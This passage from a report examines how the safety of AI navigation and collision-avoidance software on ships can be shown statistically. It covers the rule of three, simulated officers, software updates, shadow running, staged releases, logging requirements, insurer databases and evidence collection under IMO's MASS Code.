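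By the rule of three, showing that the chance of a collision is below one in a million per run takes three million runs without a collision. A computer can do that many runs with simulated officers. With real officers, even 1,000 runs without a collision would show only that the chance was below 0.3 per cent. The one-in-a-million result therefore depends heavily on how realistic the simulated officers are.

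Traffic models have a similar weakness. *Probabilistic Collision and Grounding Analysis*, by IALA, the international organisation for aids to navigation, describes early studies that assumed ships were spread at random over a waterway. They estimated a "causation probability", the share of possible collisions that happen. IALA warns that this share depends on the assumed traffic. For example, if a strait has 10 collisions a year and the random model gives 100,000 possible collisions, the share is 1 in 10,000. A better model, with ships keeping to their lanes, might give 40,000. Someone who used the better model with the old share would predict 4 collisions a year instead of 10.

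This approach is therefore more useful for comparing two systems than for predicting how many accidents either will have. Before trusting the predicted number, a flag administration should ask the supplier to simulate ordinary ships' bridges without the system and show that the simulation reproduces the accident rate insurers already know.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If a supplier updates the software on 1,200 ships every month, each version collects only 100 ship-years. Even if a version had no collisions, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its collision rate at 3 per cent a year, twice the ordinary rate of collision claims. Combining the records of all versions gives a much lower limit, but this assumes that no update made the system worse.

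Applying evidence from before a software update to the new version is reasonable if the update only changes a menu colour, but not if it retrains the detector. Retraining changes many of the network's parameters at once, so a model that learns to find kayaks may start missing buoys. IMO says its Maritime Safety Committee approved guidelines in May 2026 on maintaining the software of navigation equipment. Good maintenance records can show which version a ship was running, but not how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

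A supplier can recover some of this evidence with little effort by running a new detector on all its old video, since the boats in it would have been there whatever the software did. This doesn't work as well for avoidance advice, because a different turn would have changed what the other ships did next. The supplier should also hide some recordings from its developers, as in the earlier safety case.

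The next step is shadow running, in which the new version runs on working ships alongside the approved one but shows the officer nothing. The system logs every disagreement between the two. Suppose they agree on 9,900 of 10,000 objects and people review the other 100. If the new version is right in 70 cases and the old one in 30, the new one is almost certainly better overall, and people have reviewed only 1 per cent of the objects to find this out. They still need to sample the rest, because a boat that both versions miss produces no disagreement. They should also review kayaks and other dangerous objects separately.

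Shadow running can't show how officers will react to the new version, so the supplier should then release it to a few ships first. Twelve ships using it for a month provide one ship-year, or about 6,000 hours at sea. If the old version gave one false alert an hour, a rise of 10 per cent would mean 600 extra alerts, which would stand out unless they came in a few long bursts. Those ships would be expected to have 0.014 collision claims between them in that month. A staged release can therefore quickly reveal a rise in false alerts, but not a slight rise in the risk of collision.

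The logs have to include what the officer could see. In the Baltic collision, the ship's voyage data recorder was connected to only one of its two radars, and that one was on standby, so nobody could recover the radar picture. Draft text for the MASS Code called for records of autonomous navigation at the same level as a voyage data recorder. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) shows that several sponsors wanted to delete this text because they thought other provisions on data logging covered it. An advisory system on a crewed ship needs such a log just as much, and the log should record the software version, the inputs, the alert and what the officer did next.

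### Who holds the records

Most of the necessary data already exist, but in different hands:

| Holder | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Video, alerts, software versions | Ships without its system |
| Shipowner | Voyage recordings, crew reports | Other companies' ships |
| Insurer | Claims, ship identities | Bridge software, accidents too cheap to claim for |
| Flag administration | Investigations of the worst accidents | Minor accidents, hours of safe operation |

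Shipowners and suppliers both have reasons to keep their data private. A shipowner's near-miss reports could help the other side in a lawsuit, and a list of boats that a system failed to detect would help the supplier's competitors. Suppliers such as Orca AI mainly publish percentage falls in close encounters, not the number of boats their systems missed.

*The Future of Maritime Safety Report 2024*, published by the satellite communications company Inmarsat, suggests using anonymised safety data to prevent casualties. Fully anonymous data could not show whether navigation software makes accidents rarer, because nobody could match an accident to the software on board. A trusted body could instead replace each ship's identity with a code and keep the key.

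The quickest useful step would be for suppliers to give insurers a list of equipped ships, with installation dates and software versions. Cefor's database holds 366,000 ship-years and 82,000 claims since 1995, and records the identity of each ship. Its members insure, at least in part, 53 per cent of the world's ships above 20,000 gross tonnage. If half of a supplier's 1,200 ships were in the database, Cefor could detect a halving of collision claims after about three years of use. Many ships may already have sailed with the system for part of that time. Owners who buy cameras may be more careful anyway, so Cefor would also have to compare the same ships' claims before and after installation.

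From 2026, Cefor's members are to use new codes to identify every navigational claim and any machinery failure behind it, so researchers could leave out collisions that followed an engine blackout. They would need to recode older claims the same way, or the change in coding could look like a change in safety.

IMO's own database is too incomplete and too slow. According to IBJ, accident investigation reports on bulk carriers take more than two years on average to reach it. In that time, a supplier that updates its software monthly would have released more than 24 new versions.

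The MASS Code's experience-building phase is a chance to collect better evidence. Shipping Australia's *IMO's autonomous ship code* argues that the phase should be a stress test rather than a passive reporting exercise.

When work on the mandatory Code starts in 2028, there will be far too few autonomous ships to judge their safety from accidents. Even 100 of them reporting for two years without a collision would show only that their collision rate was below 1.5 per cent a year, and that limit is slightly above the ordinary rate of collision claims. Accident counts therefore cannot show in time that these ships meet the Code's criterion of being as safe as a conventional ship. IMO should ask for reports of more frequent events: each time a person overrode the software, each fallback, and each case in which radar and camera disagreed. It should also ask for the hours without any such event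 and the waters where the ships spent them. Without those hours, IMO could not tell whether a ship that reported ten overrides performed worst in the fleet or used its software most.
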